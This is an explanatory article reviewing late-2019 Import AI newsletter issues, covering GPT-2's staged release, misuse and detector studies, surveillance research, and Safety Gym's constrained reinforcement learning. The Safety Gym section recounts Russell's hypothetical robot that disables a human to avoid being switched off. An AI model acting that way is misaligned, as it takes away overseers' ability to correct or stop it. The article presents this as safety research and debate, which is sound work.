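# Import AI, October to December 2019: the full GPT-2 release, Safety Gym, AlphaStar and the measurement of AI progress

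## What was Import AI in late 2019, and what did its issues contain?

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) research and policy. Its author, Jack Clark, is a former technology reporter who in late 2019 was policy director of OpenAI, the laboratory that built the text-writing system GPT-2. Clark also sat on the steering committee of the AI Index, a Stanford-backed annual report on the state of the field, and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In a self-description from the Anthropic years, reproduced in bigkidlab's *Newsletters*, Clark puts the readership at "more than ten thousand experts", though the audience in 2019 may have been smaller.

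Clark wrote the newsletter in his spare time, as he told readers when he joined OpenAI as "Strategy and Communications Director". He described the job as explaining AI to journalists, researchers and regulators.

Three events of the quarter come up repeatedly below, and they need some vocabulary. One was OpenAI's release of the largest version of GPT-2 on 5 November. GPT-2 is a language model, a system that learns to predict the next piece of text and can therefore also write text. People usually give a model's size in parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion (1.5B). Releasing a model in this sense means publishing its weights, the file of learned parameters, which anyone can then use to run or alter the model. Fine-tuning, a common way of altering a model, means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. OpenAI had released the smaller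 versions first and studied misuse between steps, an approach it called staged release. It hoped to influence publication norms, the shared expectations about what AI researchers publish, when and to whom.

The other two events belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. On 30 October DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced that its agent AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league of the video game StarCraft II. On 21 November OpenAI published Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for studying safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm while learning. In Safety Gym, researchers count an agent's unwanted behaviour separately from its reward and set a cap on it, called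 a cost limit. Safety Gym is also a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems.

### The missing events and the author's employer

Clark gave none of these three events an item in issues 167 to 176 or in issue 178. The issue after AlphaStar's promotion opened with an essay on whether machines can "understand" anything. The issue after the GPT-2 release opened with a Microsoft tool for programmers, and the one after Safety Gym opened with Amazon's Alexa. Clark (2020) did not cover the events in *Import AI 179* either. That issue opened with software for analysing Arabic tweets and mentioned GPT-2 only as the engine of a game.

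Clark gave no reason for passing over GPT-2, Safety Gym and AlphaStar. Reluctance to promote his employer might explain the first two, but not AlphaStar, which came from DeepMind. Three weeks after skipping AlphaStar, he wrote at length about MuZero, another DeepMind game-playing system. He may have preferred papers that readers hadn't already seen in the press, since most of his items concern little-known research, but this is a guess.

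The conflict of interest was real all the same. Clark, in *Import AI 176*, recommended AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that runs on the largest GPT-2, and did not mention that OpenAI had built the model. In other weeks he was more careful:

- In issue 169 he added "where I work" after OpenAI's name, in an item about people knocking robots off balance.
- Issue 170 had a separate section headed "OpenAI Bits & Pieces", in which he wrote about the staged release as "we".
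- In issue 171 he disclosed an affiliation with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University whose newsletter the issue recommended.
- In issue 173 he noted that the main developer of a driving simulator was a former OpenAI colleague.
- In issue 174 he mentioned that OpenAI had published a "model card", a kind of label listing a system's uses and limits, for GPT-2.
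- Clark, in *Import AI 178*, reported on the new AI Index and told readers that he had spent "a bunch of this year" working on it.

The disclosures were frequent but don't seem to have followed a fixed rule. Issues 168 and 176 summarized CSET reports without one. A regular subscriber would have known where Clark worked, but someone who received a single forwarded issue might not have.

### One issue taken apart

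Clark (2019), in *Import AI 167*, opened with the DLR Aerial Crowd Dataset, a collection of photographs for teaching software to count people from the air. Like nearly all the other items, this one starts with a headline and then a joking line between ellipses, here an equation that ends in "airborne crowd scanners". Clark then explains why the dataset is useful, saying that counting things, such as goods on a production line or ships in a port, is among the more useful jobs for AI.

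The item then describes the dataset. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center mounted cameras on a helicopter, made 16 flights over trade fairs, concerts, sports events and city centres, and kept 33 very large images. They marked 226,291 people in these images, nearly 6,900 per image, whereas most earlier aerial collections show crowds of under 1,000. A shorter paragraph covers the method, a neural network that turns each photograph into a map of crowd density.

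Clark gives his opinion under the label "Why this matters". Here he offers the mild view that as surveillance gets better, people will start to ask what its spread means for society. The item ends with links to the paper and the data.

Matthew van der Merwe wrote a section further down the newsletter, which Clark "(lightly)" edited. It usually held two short summaries of policy news or research, each with a verdict. In issue 167, van der Merwe described a Facebook argument among three well-known researchers about the dangers of advanced AI, and took a side. The section ran in eight of the eleven issues below, all except 169, 170 and 178.

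The last section is "Tech Tales", a very short science fiction story by Clark. The one in issue 167 follows a team of operators who take over a man's smart contact lenses, his phone and the billboards he walks past, until he sees his own face on a wall and turns back towards the people waiting for him. The story clearly relates to two earlier items in the issue about datasets for finding people in pictures. A list of "things that inspired this story" follows each tale.

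Clark published weekly, on Mondays. The starred dates in the table are inferred from that schedule, which every dated issue fits. He skipped 30 December, publishing issue 178 on the 23rd and issue 179 on 6 January.

| Issue | Date (2019) | Two main items |
|---|---|---|
| 167 | 7 October | Aerial crowd photographs; a NASA robot tries bomb disposal |
| 168 | 14 October | AI dispatching for warehouses; US trade limits on Chinese AI firms |
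| 169 | 21 October* | US approval for AI that sharpens medical scans; a Google test suite for computer vision |
| 170 | 28 October* | A contest to detect deepfakes; Google puts a language model into its search engine |
| 171 | 4 November* | Ethics principles for the Pentagon; a T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors |
| 172 | 11 November | The US security commission's interim report; Google software that repairs code |
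| 173 | 18 November* | A dataset of filmed fights; GPT-2 applied to Russian propaganda |
| 174 | 25 November* | DeepMind's MuZero; satellite images of disaster damage |
| 175 | 2 December* | China's policing software in Xinjiang; Germany's plan for AI regulation |
| 176 | 9 December | Facebook's player of the card game Hanabi; a correction on Chinese AI spending |
| 178 | 23 December | The AI Index 2019; fake Facebook accounts with AI-made faces |

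### Surveillance

Clark gave more attention to surveillance technology than to any other subject. The second crowd dataset in issue 167, WiderPerson, contains 13,382 images that researchers in China and the United States collected through Google, Bing and Baidu, with 399,786 labels for pedestrians, riders, partly hidden people and crowds. Systems trained first on WiderPerson and then on an older American dataset beat systems trained only on the American one. The data is therefore useful for images outside WiderPerson, which is presumably why Clark remarked that the futures of surveillance and of AI research are "closely related".

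RWF-2000, in issue 173, moves from detecting people to classifying what they do. Researchers at Duke Kunshan University and Sun Yat-sen University took 2,000 five-second clips of surveillance footage from YouTube, half of them showing violence, and trained a program to tell violent clips from nonviolent ones. It was right about 86.75% of the time. Clark called this "quite poor", and it is worse than it looks for the program's likely use, because real cameras rarely film fights. If one clip in a thousand showed a fight and the program erred equally often on violent and nonviolent clips, it would raise around 130 false alarms for each fight.

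Issue 175 covered an analysis by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists of leaked Chinese government documents about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which the police were already using in Xinjiang. The software gathered information from cameras, street checkpoints and informants, and drew up lists of people for the authorities to investigate or detain. In one week it produced 24,412 names. That figure doesn't show whether there was good reason to flag these people, and the journalists wrote that the criteria were often innocuous. Clark compared the platform to Chile's attempt in the 1970s to run its economy by computer and to the files of the East German secret police, but he thought the new systems "might actually work".

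The newsletter also covered the United States. In issue 173, Van der Merwe reported that the US military's biometric database held records on 7.4 million people, and that biometric and forensic matches had led to 1,700 arrests or deaths between 2008 and 2017. He worried about accuracy. In issue 172, Clark summarised a Reddit thread in which machine-learning researchers argued over the number of surveillance papers from Chinese laboratories. Some thought scientists need not concern themselves with consequences, some thought the question reflected paranoia about China, and some asked about the United States. One researcher who worked on recognising individual animals pointed out that methods perfected on people were helping to monitor endangered species.

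Import AI also covered research on evading detection. A team from Northeastern University, IBM and MIT designed a T-shirt pattern that confuses software for detecting people, even when the cloth creases. The pattern fooled one common detector 65% of the time and another 79% of the time, but it succeeded less often against several detectors working together.

Clark mostly reported researchers' results without much argument. The main exception was his item in issue 178 on a paper called *The Liar's Walk*. Researchers at the universities of North Carolina and Maryland had asked 88 people to walk around a campus, sometimes naturally and sometimes deceptively, and had trained a program that told the two apart with 93.4% accuracy. Clark compared the project to nineteenth-century attempts to read character from skulls, and called the accuracy an illusion. His objection is sound, because a program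 that recognises volunteers acting on instructions may not recognise real liars. He had already criticised the paper on Twitter, and noted with some approval that the researchers had since posted a new version with a longer discussion of its limits.

### Robots and products

The robotics items are more cheerful, though many describe failures. In issue 167, NASA and its partners had Valkyrie, a two-legged robot designed for space, cross broken ground, squeeze through a gap, open a car door and put a mock bomb into a container. The robot had an hour and was not allowed to drop the bomb. Successful runs took 37 minutes on average, and even under the best conditions, half the time was spent on pauses by the human operators. Clark (2019) led *Import AI 168* with a Hitachi program that schedules work in factories and warehouses. It beat seven rival methods in most tests, all of which were run in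 simulation.

Issue 175 included an item on how far simulation can mislead. Researchers at Vermont, Yale and Tufts designed soft robots on a two-by-two-by-two grid. Each of the eight positions could hold a passive silicone cube, hold an inflatable one, or stay empty, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, possible designs. The researchers built a selection and compared them with their simulated versions. Many worked, but no friction setting made all the simulated robots move in the same direction as the real ones. One robot pushed itself along in simulation but pulled itself in the opposite direction in the physical test.

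A security robot patrolling a Los Angeles park was marked "POLICE", but the company had not yet connected its alert button to the police. When a woman ran to the robot during a fight and pressed the button, nothing happened, and the robot rolled on, reminding visitors to keep the park clean.

Language models, by contrast, were already earning money. Google published a model called BERT in October 2018, and a year later was using it to help rank results for about one in ten searches, by its own estimate. Microsoft applied large models of this type to every Bing query. It first had to cut the time per query from 77 milliseconds to 6 by moving the work to graphics processors. Clark thought the main news was how quickly the research had gone from paper to product. The Microsoft tool that opened issue 172 applied the same technique to programming, suggesting the rest of a line of code as the programmer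 typed.

### Governments

Van der Merwe supplied most of the news about government plans. In issue 172 he summarised the interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, a body of technology executives and officials advising the US Congress. The commission judged federal research funding too low for the country to stay ahead of China. It recommended that the armed forces work more closely with industry and recruit more specialists, and that the government protect the American lead in hardware while cooperating with other countries on ethics and safety. The week before, Clark had covered a proposal by the two directors of a Stanford AI institute for $12 billion a year in federal spending, at a time when the non-defence AI budget was about $1 billion.

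Issue 171 also carried five ethics principles for military AI. Van der Merwe's heading credits them to the Department of Defense, but they were proposals from the Defense Innovation Board, an expert panel that advises it. Under them:

- people exercise appropriate judgment over AI systems and stay responsible for them;
- the department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias;
- its engineers understand the technology well enough to audit it;
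- each system has a defined field of use, and the department tests it within that field throughout its life;
- systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic controls can switch them off if they start to escalate a conflict.

Van der Merwe found this encouraging because a race between armies to cut corners on safety would be "disastrous for everyone". However, much in the principles depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted, and he did not pursue this.

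Van der Merwe was less enthusiastic about a proposal from Germany's Data Ethics Commission to sort AI applications into five levels by the likelihood and severity of harm. Levels three and four would face strict transparency and oversight requirements, and level five would be fully or partially banned. The commission wanted the scheme to apply across the European Union. Van der Merwe expected people in AI policy to dislike it, because they had generally warned against early and rigid rules, but he also thought it likely to influence European law. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 also sorts systems by risk.

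Van der Merwe's most useful contribution of the quarter may have been a correction. He had twice repeated in the newsletter that China's government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. In issue 176 he reported a CSET estimate of $2.0–8.4 billion for 2018, which was very rough but close to what the US government planned to spend in 2020. He found it "unsettling" how easily a wrong number had become widely accepted, and Clark printed the admission under its own heading.

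## How did the staged release of GPT-2 end, and what did Import AI say about it?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. It released the other three over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which OpenAI published in August and updated in November, explained the reasoning. Clark co-wrote it. Larger models tend to write better, so OpenAI held the larger versions back longer, partly to give other people time to prepare.

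| Month (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A blog post and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four models; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report; a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report; a stronger detector |

Some articles from 2019 give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. These are the same models.

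### Why OpenAI released the last model

In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full 1.5B model within a few months, unless its research partners found something alarming or people misused the 774M version. It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2.

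In its November release post, OpenAI acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, without naming them. This removed much of the reason for holding GPT-2 back, but OpenAI said it had continued the staged release to give developers of future, more powerful models a complete test case. Solaiman and colleagues added that secrecy no longer offered much protection, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and anyone determined enough could rebuild it.

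OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and had found talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code. Most of these people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the talk had died down by May. However, forum monitoring mainly catches amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals, who were also the people most able to build such a model themselves.

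### Did people believe what GPT-2 wrote?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested this with news stories. OpenAI used each of the three larger models to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out stray advertisements, but nobody selected the best stories. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

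The average was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. The gap between the last two was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the largest model. The 774M model was already public, so releasing the 1.5B model would add little risk if it was barely more convincing.

This is a reasonable argument, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more respondents. All the stories also started from one sentence on one subject. Averages may be the wrong measure too, because a propagandist can generate a hundred stories and post only the best. Nineteen people gave a story from the 1.5B model full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774M model. Credibility rose more between the 355M and 774M models, and OpenAI had already released the 774M model in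 August.

In an earlier round, where people had picked the most readable stories by hand, readers found about 66% of the 355M model's output credible. They found around 75% of the two larger models' output credible, which was statistically similar to the figure for real New York Times articles. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away. One person in the later survey complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, while another reader of the same model's output thought it "very well researched". Some suspected fake news, but nobody said they thought a machine had written it.

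OpenAI's other main misuse study came from a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They then checked whether the output used the vocabulary of each ideology and whether a program could group it by ideology. The output mostly passed both checks, though it occasionally argued against the ideology it was meant to imitate. The study shows that fine-tuning can produce propaganda that stays on topic, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone. The researchers had yet to run their planned survey of human readers.

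### Why 95% accuracy is not enough

OpenAI released a program for detecting GPT-2's writing along with the 1.5B model. Solaiman and colleagues tested it on 5,000 passages written by people and 5,000 generated by GPT-2. It classified about 95% of the passages correctly when the generated ones came from the largest model.

The test passages were several hundred words long, and the detector was less accurate on short ones. It needed about 70 words, more than most tweets contain, to exceed 90% accuracy. Accuracy also depended on the sampling method, the rule for choosing each next word from the model's predictions. Some detectors trained on text from one method did no better than chance on text from another, although training on text from a varied method called nucleus sampling largely fixed this. Fine-tuning also made detection harder. In an earlier experiment, accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI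 fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews.

Even a reliable 95% would cause trouble on a real website. Suppose that a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text, and that 100 of 10,000 posts are synthetic:

- It catches 95 of the 100 synthetic posts.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 human posts, which is 495.
- It therefore raises 590 flags, of which 95, or about 16%, are correct.

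A site that deleted every flagged post would delete five human posts for each synthetic one. At 99% accuracy, half the flags would be correct. At 99.9%, the detector would catch nearly all the synthetic posts and wrongly flag about ten human ones, so roughly 91% of its flags would be correct. In August, OpenAI had written that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. By that standard, its November detector was a research tool. OpenAI acknowledged this and recommended combining detection with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as the number of accounts that share an internet address.

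Clark made a similar point in issue 173, two weeks after the release, when Twitter asked the public how it should treat synthetic media. Twitter was considering warning labels, links to news coverage and, where a post could lead to serious harm, removal. Clark guessed that the best deepfake detectors were right about 95% of the time and doubted that they would pass 99%. He expected platforms to avoid automatic removal because too many false alarms would annoy users. As a result, he thought they would carry a mixture of real and fake material for some years. He didn't mention that his employer had just published a detector with the same problem.

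The Middlebury researchers found a use for a much weaker detector, GROVER, which the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built to both write and detect fake news. It missed most of the synthetic text from the researchers' fine-tuned models, but it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. If such a detector flags even one or two percent of the posts from a single network of accounts, an investigator has good reason to look closer. The sample was small, but the reasoning holds as long as those few flags are trustworthy.

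### GPT-2 in the newsletter

Import AI first mentioned the 1.5B model in issue 175, about four weeks after its release, in a list of four models that the company Hugging Face had added to its free software library. Clark said that libraries like this speed up the move from research to commercial products. He did not mention that OpenAI had held the model back for nine months, though programmers could now load it as easily as any other model in the library.

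Most of the other GPT-2 items are about uses people found for it. In issue 172, alongside Microsoft's code-completion tool, Clark mentioned one based on GPT-2 that the startup TabNine had released that summer. He expected similar systems to predict sequences of chemical compounds before long. In issue 176 he described playing the text-adventure game AI Dungeon as a rogue named Vert. He kept ordering his character to travel through time, and the game handled this fairly well, with buildings crumbling or growing as the years passed and, at one point, all the other humans vanishing.

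Clark wrote the fiction in that issue with help from GPT-2. The story follows a father who writes an endless bedtime story with the help of a machine. Clark printed it a second time with GPT-2's passages, about a tenth of the text, in bold. He compared GPT-2 to a pad of sticky notes because he generated many possible next steps, chose one and wrote around it. GPT-2 supplied some of the plot turns, including a distant fire that disappears and a mountain that a dragon mistakes for another dragon. The experiment was small, but it showed what the model was good for more concretely than anything else Clark printed that quarter.

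Clark also covered misuse, reporting in issue 173 that researchers at the security company FireEye had fine-tuned GPT-2 on tweets attributed to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran propaganda accounts on social media. They used the results to imitate such tweets and to recognise them. FireEye's aim was defensive, but its researchers thought the work supported the warnings about malicious use. Clark wrote that their classifier could identify some of the tweets accurately, but gave no figure.

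Issue 174 covered GPTrue or False, a browser extension that ran OpenAI's detector on text from web pages. Clark didn't mention its accuracy, although it would have given wrong answers on many short comments. In the same issue he welcomed Google's first model cards and predicted that a standard way of labelling AI systems would emerge within a few years. OpenAI's card for GPT-2 drew on tests for bias, in which the model tended, for example, to describe criminals as men.

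### The argument over publication norms

Many machine-learning researchers had disliked OpenAI's decision from the start. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that a respected laboratory was endangering the field's habit of open publication. Google had released its BERT model in full only months earlier, and much research had followed. EFF wanted OpenAI to give academics the complete GPT-2.

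OpenAI did share it with some of them. Four institutions became partners, on terms that Solaiman and colleagues summarised in their report. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. The agreements took a lot of work to negotiate, and the report concluded that no standard form would suit everyone. Academics elsewhere had to wait for the full release or build a replica.

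According to CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, policy specialists were kinder and largely welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. This defence concedes much of the critics' case, but the two sides still disagree about whether a laboratory should try out such norms on a fairly harmless model. Researchers who wait for a dangerous model will have no agreed procedure when it arrives, but people may stop taking the warnings seriously if the trial comes too early.

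Twelve days before the final release, Crootof (2019) took the policy specialists' side in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, published in the online magazine Lawfare. Crootof, a law professor, called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur", meaning an organisation that tries to establish a new standard of behaviour. She thought the debate was useful whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. She wanted researchers to ask who might be hurt, how badly and how soon, whether anyone could repair the damage, and what society would lose if they kept the work private. She also worried that a company could cite safety as a pretext for protecting a commercial secret. She therefore wanted researchers to explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge their reasons. This would help outsiders spot a weak excuse, though they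 may struggle to check a plausible one without access to the model.

Clark summarised the article in issue 170. He described OpenAI's caution in his own words and ended with Crootof's suggestion that researchers make a habit of imagining how their work could go wrong. He didn't tell his readers that Crootof had thanked him, in a note below her article, for conversations that informed it.

OpenAI had described the staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term that *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* traces to computer security. In that field, someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell the manufacturer privately, and the manufacturer can fix it before the public hears. The comparison with GPT-2 is limited because no one can fix newspaper readers' credulity in the same way. A delay still helps if people use it to build detectors or warn the public,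 but nine months of work had produced a detector that OpenAI considered inadequate.

Some other researchers adopted the norm. GROVER's developers at first kept their largest model private, partly because of OpenAI's argument, and Hugging Face held back some of its own models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and announced that he would publish the result in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Two researchers at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show how feasible it was. A norm that depends on everyone's cooperation can't keep a model out of circulation once anyone refuses, but it may still lead researchers to examine the risks before they publish.

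Clark returned to the question in issue 178, with stronger evidence of harm. Facebook had removed two networks of fake accounts, one apparently backed by Georgia's government and the other based in Vietnam and aimed mainly at Americans. Deeptrace, a company that detects synthetic images, thought AI had generated some of the profile pictures. Clark attributed them to StyleGAN, a program that creates photographs of people who don't exist, and pointed out that NVIDIA had released it as open source. He hoped the case would make developers think harder about the consequences of publishing. But fake accounts are much older than StyleGAN, and Clark gave no evidence that the generated pictures had made these accounts more effective.

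### Clark's verdict five years later

By June 2024 Clark was at Anthropic and much less sure that OpenAI had been right. He wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted in 2019 did happen, but mostly much later and with better systems, and that so far they had mattered less than he expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed.

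He thought OpenAI had gone wrong by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, when few organisations have that much skill and money. Misuse spread once companies offered interfaces that anyone could use, such as ChatGPT. He also regretted making claims without experiments to support them, but called the study of synthetic news a helpful exception.

Clark admitted he suspected that the delay had led to more replicas of GPT-2, because researchers wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He named GROVER, the Brown model and CTRL, a language model from Salesforce. The Brown model fits this explanation better than the other two, which OpenAI had cited in 2019 as signs that its caution was catching on. The GROVER team had limited its release, and Salesforce had tried out a review process based on OpenAI's work with other companies. Perhaps OpenAI's caution can both provoke a laboratory into building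 a model and persuade it to release that model carefully, but Clark's suspicion is hard to test.

His argument about cost is stronger. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019, deliberately doubling a public estimate, and at $500 in 2024, also doubled. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gave a figure of about $20. Both figures are rough, but on either one the cost had fallen at least two-hundredfold in five years, and Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so quickly. His argument applies to a model of fixed ability, and applies less to the newest and most expensive models, which few organisations can afford to train at any given time.

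Clark also drew a lesson for government policy. He had become wary of licensing AI developers and of proposals to halt development, because governments seldom give back powers. He still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

### How companies release models now

OpenAI published no more open-weight language models until August 2025, when it released two called gpt-oss. Its strongest models, like those of Anthropic and Google, run on servers their developer controls or supervises, and customers pay to use them without receiving the weights.

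This allows a different kind of staging. In 2019 OpenAI released smaller models before larger ones. In 2026 Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to a handful of organisations because it judged existing safeguards insufficient, then released a public version with new ones less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The current versions follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to one underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

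A developer can also withdraw this kind of access. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Anthropic had pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. OpenAI could not have done that with GPT-2 after November 2019, because anyone could download the weights and keep a copy.

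## What was Safety Gym, and what did it show about safe exploration?

Safety Gym deals with harm that an AI system might cause by itself while pursuing a goal its designers gave it, as did the Facebook argument that van der Merwe summarised in issue 167. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because of a different risk, that people might misuse it.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, had posted an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a machine needs no such drive to be dangerous. In the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he describes a toy world in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that disables the human first.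 The robot's best strategy includes pressing the button, however unlikely the human is to switch it off.

LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out "safeguard terms in the objective", and that they could add more terms when problems appeared. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this example supported his case, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, thought people might well learn to handle the problem, but worried that as systems grew more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time for correction. He suggested that LeCun, unlike Russell, was satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success.

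Van der Merwe sided with Russell. He wrote that companies and governments will probably build the most powerful systems, and that they often fail to do what people want even now. Clark added a note that OpenAI had published research on the need for developers to coordinate.

Russell is right about his toy world, though a designer can add a safeguard to it, as LeCun says, by penalizing the robot for disabling the human. The designer must then decide how large the penalty should be. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 points and the human would switch the robot off one time in ten. Disabling the human then gains the robot 1 point on average, so a penalty of half a point would not stop it, but a penalty of 2 points would. In a realistic task nobody knows these figures beforehand, and Safety Gym addresses this difficulty.

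### Why harm gets its own score

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave two reasons for keeping harm out of the reward. First, a designer who subtracts a penalty for harm has to choose the size of the penalty before training and can only check the choice by training the agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe agent does not limit the harm done during training.

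OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well, reckless driving may be profitable. OpenAI instead proposes that the designer choose an acceptable collision rate and the training algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

This approach is called constrained reinforcement learning. Its aim is to

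maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the agent's policy, J_r is the total reward it collects in an average episode (one attempt at the task), J_c is the total cost in an average episode, and d is the cost limit.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

Each Safety Gym environment runs in a physics simulator and combines one of three robots with one of three tasks. Point moves on a flat surface, with one control for turning and another for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, so even driving straight takes coordination. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and must learn to walk before it can do anything else. In the Goal task the robot travels to a series of marked places, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box to a series of places.

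The things to avoid include:

- hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot must not enter;
- vases, fragile blocks that it must not touch;
- pillars, which don't move;
- gremlins, which do;
- the wrong buttons, in the Button task.

Level 0 has none of these, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. That makes 27 environments, 18 of them with constraints. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

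In the experiments, each step with an unsafe interaction counted as 1 and every other step as 0. The limit was 25 per 1,000-step episode, so an agent could behave unsafely for 2.5% of the time and still pass. Spending one step in a hazard counted the same as hitting a gremlin.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The main method that Ray and colleagues tested is called Lagrangian, after a standard technique for optimising under constraints. It looks for the policy with the highest value of

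J_r − λ(J_c − d)

where λ is the current price of a unit of cost. The algorithm raises λ while the agent's cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under the limit.

In an invented case with d = 25, there are only two policies to choose from. Policy A has a reward of 20 and a cost of 50, and policy B has a reward of 14 and a cost of 24.

| λ | Score of policy A | Score of policy B |
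|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 − 0.1 × 25 = 17.5 | 14 + 0.1 × 1 = 14.1 |
| 0.3 | 20 − 0.3 × 25 = 12.5 | 14 + 0.3 × 1 = 14.3 |

The two scores are equal when 20 − 25λ = 14 + λ, which gives a λ of about 0.23, a value the designer never had to find. The algorithm selects the dangerous policy when λ is below that value and the safe one when it is above.

The example also shows a weakness, which is that the algorithm can meet the limit on average while breaking it badly in some rounds. Suppose that λ starts at zero and changes by 0.002 in each round for every unit of cost above or below the limit. Policy A exceeds the limit by 25, so λ rises by 0.05 a round and reaches 0.25 after five rounds, when the algorithm switches to B. B is one unit under the limit, so λ then falls by 0.002 a round, and ten rounds later the algorithm switches back to A. In the long run it picks A about once in 26 rounds, and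 the average cost is (50 + 25 × 24) / 26, which is exactly the limit of 25. Real algorithms change their policies gradually, but their costs swing around the limit in a similar way.

### The results

Ray and colleagues first tested PPO and TRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, without giving them any information about costs. They then tested a Lagrangian version of each, along with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments with constraints, as percentages of PPO's results. "Excess cost" is how far the trained agent exceeded the limit, and "cost rate" is the share of unsafe steps throughout training.

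| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

The Lagrangian versions removed nearly all the excess cost but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the cost limit in almost every environment. This was surprising because the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, with Achiam as lead author, had found the opposite. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO's calculations, which they thought mattered more in these harder environments. They had also left out a component of the 2017 version that learned to predict failures.

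Results varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's reward with Point but only 5% with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing with Doggo. Unconstrained agents learned to walk, so the hard part was learning to walk and stay safe at the same time. Low safety costs alone are weak evidence of skill, because a robot that makes little progress is easier to keep safe.

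### What a cost limit can't do

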